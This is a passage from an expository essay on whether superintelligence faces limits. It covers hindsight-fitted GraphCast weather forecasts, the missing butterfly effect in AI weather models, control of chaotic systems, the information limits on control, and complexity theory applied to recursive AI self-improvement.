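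For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim extended the fitting to 32 days. The anomaly correlation for 500-hectopascal height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill was statistically detectable for 33 days. The forecast weather patterns stayed about as strong as real ones for most of the period, so this was not just a result of blurring.

When they ran Pangu-Weather from the same 732 adjusted states, its squared error four days ahead fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. They had found similar gains in both models in an earlier case study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, but not in this larger sample. Part of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two moments in a GraphCast starting state and doesn't use vertical air speed. But the difference also suggests that many of the adjustments corrected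 faults in GraphCast itself.

### What fitting with hindsight can prove

The experiment proves that there are starting states, close to the best available estimate of the real atmosphere, from which GraphCast follows the large-scale weather for most of a month. Vonich and Hakim claim no more than this about forecasting, and say that nobody yet knows how to find such states in real time.

This result doesn't prove that anyone could have made these forecasts on their start dates. The 27.5 days of practical skill fall entirely within the 32 days of weather used to fit the forecasts, so a forecast starting on the first of the month already contains information about the weather on the twentieth.

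The runs fitted to 14 days provide a partial check, because the fitting did not use the weather after that. Their errors stayed below those of the ordinary forecasts until nearly day 30. After day 14, though, the errors grew about as fast as they do early in an ordinary forecast. A new forecast launched on day 14 from a fairly accurate starting state would behave in much the same way, so the fit to the weather on day 14 could account for the extra skill.

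Chaos also makes this kind of fitting easier, because an optimiser that is given the target can steer the model towards it with small changes to the starting state, even making up for mistakes in the model. But the starting state contains only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32-day record it is fitted to, so it can't simply store the answers.

Vonich and Hakim consider whether they might have found something like an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that exploits a quirk of a neural network. They think this unlikely, partly because adversarial attacks are meant to increase a network's error, whereas their method reduces it. This is not a strong argument, because some attacks reduce the distance between the network's output and one the attacker has chosen. Their other evidence is better. The adjustments form broad, coherent patterns that on average strengthen the Hadley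 circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Separate studies have found that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. The method also worked on twelve cases from another reconstruction of past weather, one that GraphCast was not trained on.

Without knowing the future, a forecaster could reuse only the average adjustment. When Vonich and Hakim added it to the ordinary starting states, the error over 30 days fell by only 1 to 2 per cent, so nearly all the improvement depended on adjustments specific to each date.

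Those adjustments also had to be extremely precise. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, was too imprecise for fits much beyond 14 days, so the longer fits used 64-bit arithmetic. In a separate test, Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from pairs of nearly identical states. From the third day, the difference between them doubled about once a day. At that rate, it would grow 17-million-fold by day 27 if nothing stopped it. A forecaster would therefore need to match the fitted state to roughly one part in ten million for the forecast to stay skilful for 27 days, which is far beyond any foreseeable instrument. So even in GraphCast, better reasoning about the same observations would not be enough to find these states.

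### Weather models without the butterfly effect

The daily doubling in GraphCast is chaos, but not the accelerating growth of small errors that Lorenz proposed in 1969. AI weather models generally lack that accelerating growth. In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) gave an AI model tiny initial errors, and it completely failed to reproduce the fast early growth seen in physics-based models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Selz and Craig found the same failure in models with very different designs, including some that generate many possible forecasts and one that combines a neural network with physical equations.

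Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the failure to the training data. ERA5 leaves out small-scale motions, and AI models are usually trained on snapshots of it several hours apart. A network trained on these data can learn how thunderstorms affect the large-scale flow on average without simulating the storms themselves, so it has no thunderstorm errors that could spread to larger scales.

They tested this on the Lorenz 96 equations, with 8 slow variables that stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones that stand for small-scale motion. They trained networks of the same design on different selections of data from this system. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but had no butterfly effect. The Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables in these networks was about an eighth of its true value. Networks trained on every variable at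 every time step showed fast error growth resembling the butterfly effect, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather allowed a similar test on real weather, because it consists of four separately trained networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, the errors grew more like those in a physics-based model, and the period of skilful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that this isn't the true butterfly effect, since even hourly ERA5 data omit most small-scale motion.

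The fall may also have a simpler cause, which is that each run of a network adds its own errors. The one-hour network needs 48 runs to forecast two days ahead, while the 24-hour network needs only nine to forecast nine days ahead. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, found that a simple AI model forecast much better when it jumped straight to the target time than when it got there in many small steps. The Lorenz 96 tests separate the two explanations better, because in those tests Hassanzadeh and colleagues could also add the fast variables without changing the time step.

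A stranger result supports their explanation. They trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one recovered the past with practical skill for 6.5 days. This should be impossible in practice for the real atmosphere. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences as time runs forward, so running the equations backwards magnifies those differences very rapidly. A network that can do it must have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

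### Does this undermine the 30-day result?

A sceptic will say that the model Vonich and Hakim used lacks fast-growing small-scale errors. If those errors are what make the weather unpredictable after two weeks, a model without them will allow longer forecasts. The same experiment might fail in a physics-based model with realistic thunderstorms, and Vonich and Hakim have not yet tried it.

Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion. GraphCast followed the large-scale flow of the real atmosphere for a month without representing small motions such as thunderstorms and gusts. If those motions quickly disrupted the large-scale flow, the model should not have been able to follow it for that long. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect the larger scales only weakly, and that errors in the large-scale starting state matter most. If so, the lack of a butterfly effect in an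 AI model would not be a serious flaw.

Their argument would be strong if the starting states had come only from earlier observations, but they were fitted to the later weather. Suppose that a group of thunderstorms on day 5 shifts the jet stream on day 12. ERA5 records the shift, and the fitting can adjust the state on day 0 so that GraphCast produces the same shift without any thunderstorms. The real large-scale flow on day 0 need not have contained any sign of the shift. GraphCast could therefore reproduce the weather afterwards even if there is a strict limit on predicting it, and the sceptical reading seems better supported.

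But the sceptic's evidence also comes from models, and the ordinary performance of AI forecasts can't settle the matter. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, error growth from small scales made little difference when the initial errors were as large as today's, so a model that omits this growth loses little accuracy over ten days. Omitting it would matter much more once forecasters had reduced their initial errors several-fold. A better test would be to improve the starting states using only past observations and see whether forecasts stayed skilful beyond 15 days.

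### How the limit changes with the question

Even for the same atmosphere, the forecast horizon depends on what people want to forecast, at what scale, and how they decide that a forecast has failed.

| What is forecast | Approximate horizon | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rain from thunderstorms and storm clusters | 1–2 days | Kieu, from earlier studies |
| Strength of a tropical cyclone after its peak | 1–3 days | Kieu, from earlier studies |
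| Midlatitude wind patterns smaller than 200 km | Under 3 days | Zhang and colleagues, tiny initial errors |
| Midlatitude wind patterns smaller than 1,000 km | Under 10 days | Zhang and colleagues, tiny initial errors |
| Midlatitude 500-hectopascal height | 13–15 days | Zhang and colleagues, tiny initial errors, ACC of 0.6 |
| Midlatitude weather in simulations that allow thunderstorms | 17 days | Vonich and Hakim, from earlier studies, errors level off |
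| Tropical weather in the same kind of simulation | Over 20 days | Vonich and Hakim, from earlier studies, errors level off |
| Forecasts that combine many simulations | About 23 days | Vonich and Hakim, from an earlier study |

The longer horizons partly reflect easier tests. Errors can still be growing several days after the anomaly correlation has dropped below 0.6, and combining many simulations cancels some of their random errors. So a forecast said to break the two-week limit may only have been tested differently.

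The best estimate is that forecasts of large-scale midlatitude weather could be extended by another three to five days. Forecast skill has improved by about one day per decade, so at the same pace this would take another 30 to 50 years. A superintelligence might do it much sooner by building better models and extracting more from the same observations. On present evidence, it still could not predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon two months away.

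But even a few extra days of warning can be very valuable. In 2016 the US National Hurricane Center forecast an Atlantic storm's position five days ahead more accurately, on average, than it had forecast positions two days ahead in 1990. Three extra days are little on the scale of the atmosphere's long-run behaviour, but they give a coastal city much more time to evacuate. Zhang and colleagues say this improvement may have saved billions of dollars.

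## Can an agent steer a chaotic system it cannot predict?

The two-week limit on weather forecasts applies to someone who observes the atmosphere without intervening in it. Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann hoped to control the weather as well as predict it. *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, a paper on chaos, quotes him as saying, "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." He thought an unstable atmosphere would respond to small pushes in the right places.

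The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled this plan in *Infinite in All Directions* (1988) and thought chaos had ruined it. In his view, a small push only turns one chaotic motion into another, so a chaotic system is as hard to control as it is to predict. Two years later, three researchers at the University of Maryland published a method that proved him wrong, at least for fairly simple systems.

### Small pushes and short forecasts

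Chaos amplifies a deliberate push at the same exponential rate as an error. A push a thousandth as large as the system's ordinary variation therefore makes a difference as large as that variation after about 6.9 Lyapunov times. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000) point out in *The control of chaos* that systems without chaos don't offer this leverage, so pushes generally have to be about as large as the motion itself.

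The agent also has to know which way to push. Feedback control solves this by repeatedly measuring the system and correcting it. Each measurement replaces the old forecast, so an error can grow only until the next measurement. Someone can balance a broom on one hand without knowing which way it will lean in a minute, because they only need to know which way it is falling now.

Vincent (2001) notes that engineers had used ordinary linear feedback on potentially chaotic systems for years before anyone spoke of controlling chaos. In linear feedback, the correction is proportional to the deviation. These controllers suppressed the chaos, and the Maryland group's new idea was to use it.

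### Waiting for the right moment

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, start from the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. Each is a path that the system would repeat forever if it were exactly on it, but small deviations from the path grow. Left alone, the system drifts close to one of these orbits, follows it briefly and then wanders off towards another. Their method has four steps:

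1. Record the system's behaviour, and use the record to find some of its short unstable orbits.
2. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance. Measure how quickly nearby states leave it, and how the orbit shifts when some adjustable parameter changes.
3. Leave the system alone until it happens to come close to that orbit.
4. Change the parameter slightly, so that the system next lands on the orbit or on a path leading into it. Repeat this on every pass.

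The controller doesn't need the system's equations, since a long record of one measured quantity can be enough. It also doesn't need to forecast beyond the next pass.

The logistic map, one of the simplest chaotic systems, shows how the method works. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into

r x(1 − x),

then does the same to the result, over and over. At r = 3.9 the sequence is chaotic. But one value, x* = 1 − 1/r = 0.744, produces itself, so it is an unstable orbit with a period of one step. The slope of the map there is r(1 − 2x*) = −1.9, which means that a small deviation from x* nearly doubles at each step and changes sign.

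Now suppose the controller can adjust r slightly. Near x*, raising r by δr raises the next value by x*(1 − x*)δr, or 0.191 δr. The next deviation will therefore be about

−1.9(x − x*) + 0.191 δr.

This is zero when

δr ≈ 9.97(x − x*).

If x is 0.01 too high, the controller must raise r by about 0.1, to just under 4. Without this correction, the deviation exceeds 0.1 after four steps, and x has fallen to 0.47 after five. The correction shrinks the deviation to about 0.0009 in a single step. Some deviation remains because the formula treats the map as a straight line near x*. The next correction is less than a tenth as large and reduces the deviation to less than 0.00001.

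A forecaster who knew x to one part in a million would lose track of it within about 30 steps, but the controller can hold it at 0.744 indefinitely, using corrections that become tiny if nothing disturbs the system. *Almost Periodicity in Chaos* (2017) applies the method to the same map at r = 3.9, when the map drives a larger system and makes it chaotic. Controlling the map is enough to stabilise the larger system too.

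The controller has to wait longer if it is limited to smaller corrections. If r can change by at most 0.1, the controller can act only when x is within 0.01 of x*. A sequence that visited every part of the interval equally often would land in that range about once in 50 steps. Limiting the changes to 0.01 would increase the average wait to about 500 steps.

The wait grows even faster in two dimensions. Ott and colleagues tested their method on the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example, and derived a formula for the average wait. For the settings they used, the formula implies that shrinking the largest permitted correction tenfold makes the wait about 15 times longer. Simulations from 128 random starting states roughly followed the predicted trend.

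Random disturbances can also knock the system so far from the orbit that the controller has to wait for it to wander back. In a noisy simulation by Ott and colleagues, the system stayed near its orbit for long periods, with occasional bursts of chaos. The controller could change a parameter by up to 0.2 from its normal value of 1.29, or about 15 per cent, so the corrections in this test weren't especially small.

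The method can also stabilise only orbits that the system already has. Boccaletti and colleagues explain that small parameter changes can't control an orbit if they move it only in a direction in which deviations already shrink. They also describe an alternative that requires knowing only the orbit's period. The controller pushes the system in proportion to the difference between its present state and its state one period earlier, so the push disappears once the motion repeats.

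### Aiming at a chosen state

A chaotic system can take far too long to approach the desired orbit on its own. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990), by Troy Shinbrot and his colleagues at Maryland, introduces a technique called targeting that shortens the wait. The controller calculates where each permitted push would take the system several steps later. The possible outcomes start very close together, but chaos spreads them apart until one reaches the target. The controller then applies the push that leads there.

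In one simulated case in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), the system would typically have taken ten billion time units to come near the target without intervention, but took about ten with targeting. Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) extended the technique to a mechanical system with four variables and two independent directions in which errors grow. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues reported the first demonstration of targeting in a physical experiment in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (1992).

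Targeting requires more accurate knowledge of the system's state than holding an orbit, because measurement errors grow as fast as the effect of the push. Suppose a push is just large enough to move the system anywhere in its range, and the agent wants to hit a target to within a hundredth of that range. Without corrections along the way, the initial error must be about a hundred times smaller than the push. An agent therefore can't use a single push to hit a target beyond the prediction horizon. An agent that keeps measuring can correct its aim along the way, and the 1990 method tolerated small amounts of noise and model error.

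Small pushes cannot necessarily steer a chaotic system to every state. *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations* (2010) notes that researchers had published many targeting techniques but had seldom studied which targets are reachable.

### Ribbons, hearts and a comet

William Ditto and two colleagues tested the Maryland method on a real object within months of its publication. They used a magnetoelastic ribbon, a thin metal strip whose stiffness depends on the magnetic field around it. The strip swayed chaotically in an oscillating field. They had no equations for the ribbon, but by making small changes to the field, they kept it in a motion that repeated every cycle or every two cycles, and switched between the two at will. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists later successes with an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of convecting fluid and an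 oscillating chemical reaction.

Living tissue is harder to steer. In 1992 Alan Garfinkel and his colleagues gave pieces of rabbit heart a drug that made them beat irregularly, then applied small electrical stimuli at moments calculated from the preceding beats. A stimulus could make the next beat come earlier but could not delay it. The researchers still made the beating regular in 8 of 11 cases.

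This success doesn't prove that the heartbeat was chaotic, because in 1995 David Christini and James Collins showed that similar techniques could control a model neuron whose irregular firing came from random noise. The rabbit experiment is still good evidence that someone can steady an irregular process without being able to forecast it for long. But a small piece of tissue is much simpler than a whole heart in fibrillation, and in 2000 Boccaletti and colleagues still described controlling fibrillation in a whole heart as a future application.

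The most striking example predates the theory. NASA launched a spacecraft called ISEE-3 in 1978 to observe the solar wind from a position between the Earth and the Sun. After that mission, flight controllers used small amounts of leftover fuel to send it past the Moon five times, the last time about 120 kilometres above the surface. The flybys redirected it towards the comet Giacobini–Zinner, more than 80 million kilometres away, and in September 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

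Small burns could achieve so much because a spacecraft's path under the gravity of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun can be extremely sensitive to small changes in velocity. The controllers also had unusually good conditions, since they knew the equations of motion, could track the craft precisely and faced very little random disturbance. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) proposes using the Maryland approach to keep a spacecraft near L5, a point that orbits the Earth 60 degrees behind the Moon.

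### How much must the controller know?

Chaos still sets a minimum price for control, in information. Control theorists proved this around the turn of the century in a result known as the data-rate theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem says that a controller can keep an unstable linear system within bounds only if it receives information at a rate R of at least

R = Σ log₂|gᵢ|

bits per step. The gᵢ are the factors by which deviations grow in each unstable direction. Near x* the logistic map has one unstable direction, with a growth factor of 1.9, so the minimum is log₂ 1.9 = 0.93 bits per step.

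Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in a small interval of width w. After one step, the interval has stretched to 1.9w. Changing r shifts the interval but hardly narrows it. Learning whether x is in the upper or lower half takes one bit and cuts the width to 0.95w, so one bit per step is enough to keep the interval from growing. At less than 0.93 bits per step, the interval gets wider on average, however cleverly the controller uses the information.

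The same calculation explains how control can succeed where forecasting fails. In Heninger's simplified pinball table, errors grow fivefold at each bounce, so each bounce loses log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of precision. Predicting 12 bounces from the launch requires all 28 bits at the start, which means measuring the ball's position to the width of an atom. A player who could see and nudge the ball at every bounce would need the same total, but only about 2.3 bits at a time, so each measurement could be quite crude.

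Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd gave a more general limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They measured uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy H, in bits, and asked how much a controller could reduce it in one step. Their bound is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_open + I.

Here ΔH_open is the most uncertainty a controller could remove without measuring the system, and I is the information it gathers about the state by measuring. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

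For example, suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes in a row, which is three bits of uncertainty. Moving it a fixed number of boxes does not reduce the uncertainty. If a sensor reports which half of the row holds the ball, the controller can move it four boxes to the left whenever it is in the right half. The ball is then in one of the left four boxes, which leaves two bits of uncertainty.

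But ΔH_open can be large. If someone tips the whole row so that the ball rolls to the lowest box, friction removes all three bits without any measurement. Similarly, shaking a pendulum's pivot up and down fast enough makes the pendulum stable upside down without a sensor. This is consistent with the data-rate theorem because the shaking changes the system so that small deviations no longer grow.

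So more intelligence cannot help a controller that already uses its information perfectly but receives too little to stabilize an unstable system. It may help an agent design a better sensor or find a way to remove the instability. Those gains depend on what the agent can build or change, which neither theorem limits.

### Could anyone steer the weather?

Weather control is the most ambitious use of these ideas. In *Controlling the Global Weather* (2002), the meteorologist Ross Hoffman revived von Neumann's hope, arguing that a series of small, precisely calculated disturbances might steer the atmosphere. He and his colleagues later used computer experiments to search for changes to a hurricane's starting state that would make it less destructive.

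These experiments are far from real control. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) says that most earlier studies of modifying storms did not explicitly consider the atmosphere's sensitivity to small changes. It also argues that "perfect model" experiments can't reliably find small pushes that exploit chaos. A real controller would have only an imperfect estimate of the atmosphere and an imperfect model of its behavior.

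Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun introduced a more realistic test in 2022, called a control simulation experiment. It works as follows:

1. One run of a model plays the part of nature, and the controller can't see its true state.
2. The controller receives noisy observations of this run and uses them to estimate the state.
3. From that estimate, the controller makes several forecasts with slightly different starting states.
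4. If some of the forecasts lead to an unwanted outcome, the controller compares them with the others to find a helpful push.
5. The controller adds this small push to the nature run, and the cycle starts again.

Miyoshi and Sun kept the state of Lorenz's 1963 model in one of the attractor's two lobes with pushes that could be smaller than 3 per cent of the typical observation error. Such small pushes are enough because the controller only has to detect a coming switch between lobes and push early, not hold the state at an exact point. It uses an ensemble of forecasts to choose the direction of the push.

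Later work has tested control under harder conditions. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) uses another small set of equations by Lorenz, which models large-scale winds, and varies the force driving the winds with the seasons. The controller acts when nearby states are about to separate quickly, or when a statistical model gives warning of a dangerous kind of weather. The experiment adds noise at every step and keeps reapplying the control. The paper suggests that cloud seeding could supply the pushes in the real atmosphere, because condensing water releases heat, but it doesn't test this.

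*Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) uses a much more detailed weather model. Its methods try out interventions in the model and use the results to choose better ones, without needing to know how the model works inside. Its "real atmosphere experiment" is also a simulation, starting from observed conditions on 15 July 2007. Allowing interventions as strong as those in an earlier, idealised test sometimes made the simulated weather physically inconsistent and crashed the model. By August 2026 researchers were studying how to control limited regions, as in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026).

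All these weather results come from simulations. The closest thing to steering realistic weather for weeks may be an experiment by Vonich and Hakim, in which small changes to the starting state kept GraphCast's forecast near the observed weather for most of a month. This was in effect targeting, but they could adjust every number in the starting state at once, and they already knew the weather they were aiming for.

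Someone steering the real atmosphere would have neither advantage. Boccaletti and colleagues described controlling patterns spread out in space as an open problem in 2000, and the atmosphere is an extreme example. It has a vast number of unstable directions, and small-scale errors grow fastest. The controller would need frequent observations and a way to push the atmosphere over a wide area. It would also be hard to tell whether a push had worked, because nobody can rerun the atmosphere without the push.

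The two-week limit on forecasts does not by itself rule out steering the weather. A controller could use a forecast of a few days to make a dangerous storm less likely, then observe again and repeat this for years. It could not set the weather for a particular day next spring by intervening only today. But we don't know whether affordable interventions would be strong enough even to make a storm less likely.

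### What expert pinball players prove

The argument about pinball is largely about how to interpret what good players do. In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Heninger describes how they avoid the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball with a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. He sees this as evidence of a ceiling, arguing that players have to concentrate on the more predictable parts of the game because they can't plan where they can't predict.

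Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that good control usually looks like this, and that a sensible agent avoids situations in which only a genius could succeed. One critic claimed that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue. He cited no records, but Heninger's calculation doesn't rule this out because it leaves out the player.

Players on a pinball forum similarly say that once the ball is resting on a raised flipper, its earlier spin and speed no longer matter, and the next shot depends on the player. Friction removes the uncertainty without the player having to measure it, which is the kind of reduction Touchette and Lloyd's ΔH_open describes. The players also consider the chaotic parts of a machine the designer's best defence against experts. Heninger notes that some ramps release extra balls after several uses, and guesses that designers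 do this to bring the chaos back.

Still, an agent that avoids chaos may have to give up goals that depend on it. If the aim is to keep an untouched ball bouncing among three disks for as long as possible, Heninger's limit applies to any player, however intelligent. The limit matters much less if the player only wants a high score, and even less if the player can cheat by moving the ball with a magnet.

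The critics also argue that speed, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can partly substitute for one another. In a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, turbulent plasma would escape within milliseconds if nothing controlled it. The controllers that hold it in place are fast but fairly simple. This is good evidence that an unpredictable system can be controlled, but weaker evidence that greater intelligence brings large returns, because most of the benefit here comes from speed. A smarter agent might design a better controller, but once the controller works, further intelligence may add little.

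Some participants in these discussions objected that steering lasts only while the agent stays in contact with the system. In the logistic map, if the controller brings x to within 0.000001 of x* and then loses contact, the deviation grows 1.9-fold at each step and reaches 0.1 after about 18 steps. Getting x a thousand times closer to x* would add only another 11 steps.

A chaotic system is even harder to steer when others are steering it. A rival who measures more often can cancel a small push before it grows, and may need much less intelligence to do it. Rivals can also make themselves harder to anticipate by making some choices at random, using a source the agent can't predict or influence. To get its way, the agent would have to disable their controls or leave something in the system that keeps measuring and correcting on its behalf. People and institutions can push back in these ways,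 so a method that works on a metal ribbon may fail on them.

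## What does NP-hardness forbid?

An agent that keeps measuring and correcting can cope with an uncertain future, but it still has to work out what to do next. Working that out can take too long even when nothing is uncertain, as with the delivery company that has a perfect map. Complexity theory describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

### Easy to check, hard to find

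A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. In a route-planning problem, n could be the number of cities. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some method can always answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a method can check in polynomial time.

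The travelling salesman problem belongs to NP if we phrase it as a yes-or-no question: is there a round trip through all n cities shorter than 5,000 kilometres? Anyone who has such a route can prove that the answer is yes by adding up the distances. Finding the route is harder, because n cities allow (n − 1)!/2 round trips, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities.

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. In 3-satisfiability, the formula is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". Making the formula true means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause is satisfied. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but n variables allow 2ⁿ choices.

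A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for everything in NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-hard. He showed how to turn any program that checks proposed solutions into one long formula, which can be satisfied exactly when the program would accept some proposed solution. Richard Karp soon linked routing, packing and scheduling problems to satisfiability by further translations. A fast method for any of these problems would therefore give fast methods for all of them.

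Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* still described the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, as did 88 per cent of respondents to a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch. Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the study of algorithms, said in 2014 that he had come to believe that P = NP, though he expected that a proof would not help anyone build a fast method.

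Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not rule out methods whose running time falls between polynomial and exponential, such as one taking n^(log n) steps. The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption, does rule them out for 3-satisfiability. It holds that, for some base b greater than 1, no method solves every formula in fewer than about bⁿ steps.

*10 quick takes about AGI* explains that if P ≠ NP, not even a superintelligence could run a deterministic method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. This limit applies to exact answers for all possible inputs, including the worst, as the inputs grow without limit. It doesn't determine how long it takes to find the shortest route through one particular map of 100 cities. A program that simply printed that route would run instantly, but someone would still have to find the route first.

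### What a faster machine buys

Suppose a method takes 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem with n variables, and a machine performs a billion steps per second. In an hour it performs 3.6 × 10¹² steps, enough for 41 variables. A machine a million times faster can handle 61 in the same time, because a million is about 2²⁰. If the method took n³ steps instead, the same speedup would let the machine handle 100 times as many variables.

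In general, if a method takes bⁿ steps, a machine s times faster can handle

ln s / ln b

more variables. This is the same logarithm that limits forecasts of a chaotic system, with computing speed in place of precise measurement.

A better algorithm reduces b. In 1998 Ramamohan Paturi and three colleagues devised a method for 3-satisfiability that takes the variables in random order. For each variable, it checks whether a small group of clauses already forces the value. If so, it uses that value, and otherwise it picks one at random. If the finished assignment fails, it starts again. When a formula has only one solution, the method has to guess only about 39 per cent of the variables on average, so it needs about 2^(0.39n), or 1.31ⁿ, attempts. In 2011 Timon Hertli proved that the same bound holds for every formula.

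| Steps needed | Size solved in an hour | Size solved by a machine a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 41 | 61 |
| 1.31ⁿ | 107 | 158 |
| n³ | about 15,000 | about 1.5 million |

These figures leave out the extra work within each step, so real programs guaranteed to solve the worst case would handle fewer variables. But the better algorithm still gains 66 variables on the same machine, about three times what the million-fold faster machine gains with the old algorithm. Going from 41 variables to 107 with the old algorithm would require a machine 2⁶⁶ times faster, or about 70 billion billion times. Intelligence can help find better algorithms, so estimates based only on faster hardware understate what a smarter agent could do.

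If the exponential time hypothesis is true, no algorithm can bring the base down to 1, but nobody knows how low it can go. With a base of 1.01, the growth would still be exponential, but a machine a million times faster could handle about 1,400 more variables.

### Naam's argument about designing minds

Ramez Naam applies this kind of reasoning to machines that design better machines. He first did so in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog in February 2014. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, praised both posts but compared the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from a string of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

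Naam starts from chemistry, where modelling molecules exactly means solving the Schrödinger equation. This is infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take a number of steps that grows as n². He supposes that designing intelligence is similarly hard. In the original post, which Gwern quotes, he concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

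ChickenOfDoom, Drachefly and other commenters on Reddit asked why a mind more capable than its designers should do worse than they did. One of them explained that Naam had divided by the square root of 2 when he should have multiplied. In Naam's undated revision of *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the successor is 40 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the next is 19 per cent more intelligent than that, and the gains eventually add up to a doubling of intelligence.

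A simple model reproduces these numbers. In it, the original team has an ability of 1 and its AI has an ability of 2. The work needed to build a mind grows as the square of that mind's ability, and a designer's output is proportional to its own ability. A designer of ability A can then build a successor of ability 2√A, so successive AIs have abilities of 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4.

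Gwern objects that an AI could easily copy itself, producing a successor 100 per cent as intelligent. This refutes the 70 per cent figure but not the corrected version of the argument, in which each successor is better than its designer.

His other objection, which applies to both versions, is that Naam holds computing power fixed across generations. Naam acknowledges that the charts in his second post leave out new hardware that arrives over time, though he says they include hardware that the AI designs for itself. In the model above, multiplying computing power by c changes the successor's ability to 2√(cA). If the first AI has twice the team's computing power, its successor four times, and the next eight times, the abilities run 2, 4, 8, 16 and never level off. The ceiling of 4 therefore comes from holding computing power fixed, and the n² difficulty means only that each doubling of ability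 takes more computing power than the last.

The model's results also depend on the ability of the first AI. The 2 in 2√A is the ability of the AI that a team of ability 1 built. If the team had built an AI of ability 0.5 instead, the formula would be ½√A, and that AI would build a successor with an ability of about 0.35, or 70 per cent of its own. Naam could defend something like his original figure on these grounds, because he thinks the first smarter-than-human AI will be far less able than the tens of thousands of people behind it. But such an AI would probably work alongside those people, and together they would be more able than the team was alone.

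Naam's best evidence is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, then used those to design the next generation. Its chips kept doubling in power at roughly constant intervals. Progress didn't suddenly take off, but it did continue well past one doubling.

Complexity theory doesn't settle which growth rate is right. Designing a mind has no agreed definition as a computational problem, so n² and the exponential difficulty that Naam considers in his second post are both guesses. Complexity theorists would also class an n² problem as easy.

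By September 2026 Naam was relying on measurements of AI research instead. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts this estimate with a report on progress at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration there, but the guess relies on data that outsiders can't check.

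### Gwern's eight steps

Gwern reconstructs the general argument from complexity as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to hard complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve problems in these classes only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
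5. A slightly greater reward has only small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, then all AIs together do too.
8. So AI will have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern thinks the argument is valid but considers each of the first five premises false or doubtful. Premises 4 and 5 are about economics and competition, so the mathematics is relevant only to the first three.

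The claim that most important tasks are hard (premise 1) confuses a task with its most general version. Gwern gives sorting as an example. Any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs provably needs about n log n comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are whole numbers from a limited range, a program can count how often each number occurs and write them out in order, which takes time proportional to n. The n log n limit doesn't apply to this program because it never compares two items.

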